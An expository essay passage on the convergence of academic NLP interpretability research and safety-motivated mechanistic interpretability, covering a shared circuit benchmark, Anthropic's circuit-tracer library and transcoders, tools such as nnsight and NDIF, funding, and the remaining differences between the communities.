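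The competition is weak evidence of a merger. Two of the four teams' reports share eight of their nine authors. A third team included Arad and Belinkov, who had helped organise the competition and build the benchmark. Academics now have a common test for circuits, but few people outside the group that built it entered its first competition.

### Tools that both use

The circuit-tracer library is a better example of joint work. Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic as mentors. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it in May. That November, BlackboxNLP, the main NLP workshop on interpretability, chose the library for one of its three contributed talks. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues used the talk to present a method that Anthropic had published on its own website.

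The library relies on transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing activations it learns to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from its input, using a small number of active features. With transcoders in place of the feed-forward networks, the library can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and adds the direction $d_s$ to the residual stream, and a later feature $t$ at the same position responds to the direction $e_t$, the contribution is

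$$a_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

For instance, if feature $s$ has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of feature $t$. The library draws these connections as a graph from the input tokens to the output, with error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. According to the *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, users can then set a feature to any value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

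The original method keeps the attention weights fixed during this calculation, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Attention rollout had the same limitation in 2020. One example feature in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) responds at the end of plural subjects. NLP researchers had looked for this kind of information in recurrent networks.

Other organisations have built on the library. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists a video tutorial by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. It also lists EleutherAI's software for training transcoders on modest hardware.

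The communities also share other tools. Nanda originally wrote TransformerLens for circuit research, but academics now use it too. Bau's group at Northeastern developed nnsight, a library for reading and changing activations, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs such experiments remotely on large open models. At an ICML workshop in 2025, a talk on nnsight and NDIF directly followed one on using probes to detect high-stakes conversations.

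### Why academics adopted the name

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the shared label mostly to demand from students and funders. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability research. They also mention that student societies at elite universities discuss the field and the risks of AI over free pizza.

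According to the benchmark's acknowledgements, Belinkov, Bau and Geiger had grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and Hanna had one from OpenAI's fund for aligning very capable AI. The grants gave these academics a financial reason to use the new name, but they might have used it anyway. All four worked on causal methods that fit the name, and Belinkov and Geiger had used such methods since 2020.

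Surveys show how quickly the label "mechanistic interpretability" widened. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguished the field by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its strong safety motivation. Neither trait applies to most research on BERT. Aaron Mueller and colleagues' survey of causal mediation, which Méloux and colleagues cite, has "mechanistic interpretability for NLP" in its title.

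In 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that scattered research communities had increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". They include Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations in the field's history and cover probing at length, but their overview of interpretability still lists probing separately from mechanistic methods. They also colour-code representative citations by whether the work was formally published, which lets them include forum posts without treating them as reviewed papers.

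### What still separates them

Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that adopting the name "mechanistic interpretability" had not fully unified the communities. At that time, they had arguably merged more in name than in practice. This is less true of academic research now. Hanna's work on circuits, for example, belongs equally to both communities.

The two communities still had separate meetings in 2026, BlackboxNLP (2026) and ICML's mechanistic interpretability workshop. ACL (2026) lists eight organisers for BlackboxNLP. Seven work only at universities or public research centres, and the eighth works at both a university and a speech technology company. None works at a company that develops the largest language models.

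NLP researchers also remain more interested in linguistics and in formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules. BlackboxNLP's 2026 call for papers includes both. One paper at the 2025 workshop tested whether models notice when a plural pronoun such as *they* could refer to different groups of people. Saphra and Wiegreffe described such topics as niche but growing in mechanistic interpretability. The difference is one of emphasis, since mechanistic interpretability researchers have also used formal languages. Redwood Research, for example, tested causal scrubbing on matched brackets, a standard formal language.

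Access to the largest models differs more between companies and universities than between the two communities. The largest model in the benchmark has 8 billion weights, and exact patching was already impractical at that size. Many entries in the competition covered only some of the models, and Arad and colleagues thought this might be because entrants had limited memory or too few GPUs before the deadline. NDIF lets academics study larger open models, but researchers at Anthropic can also study Claude's internal activations, to which independent safety researchers have no more access than university linguists do.

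The communities' goals also differ. A linguist may want to know how a model represents plural subjects whether or not the answer makes AI safer, whereas many safety researchers would see little point in continuing interpretability research that didn't improve safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that safety researchers might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability and that some of its generous funding could then disappear. Google DeepMind's team has since given up on complete reverse engineering, though it still works on interpretability. Barez and colleagues organised their 2026 survey around whether understanding models makes them safer, and concluded that it was still unclear whether current methods could deal with the most serious failures.
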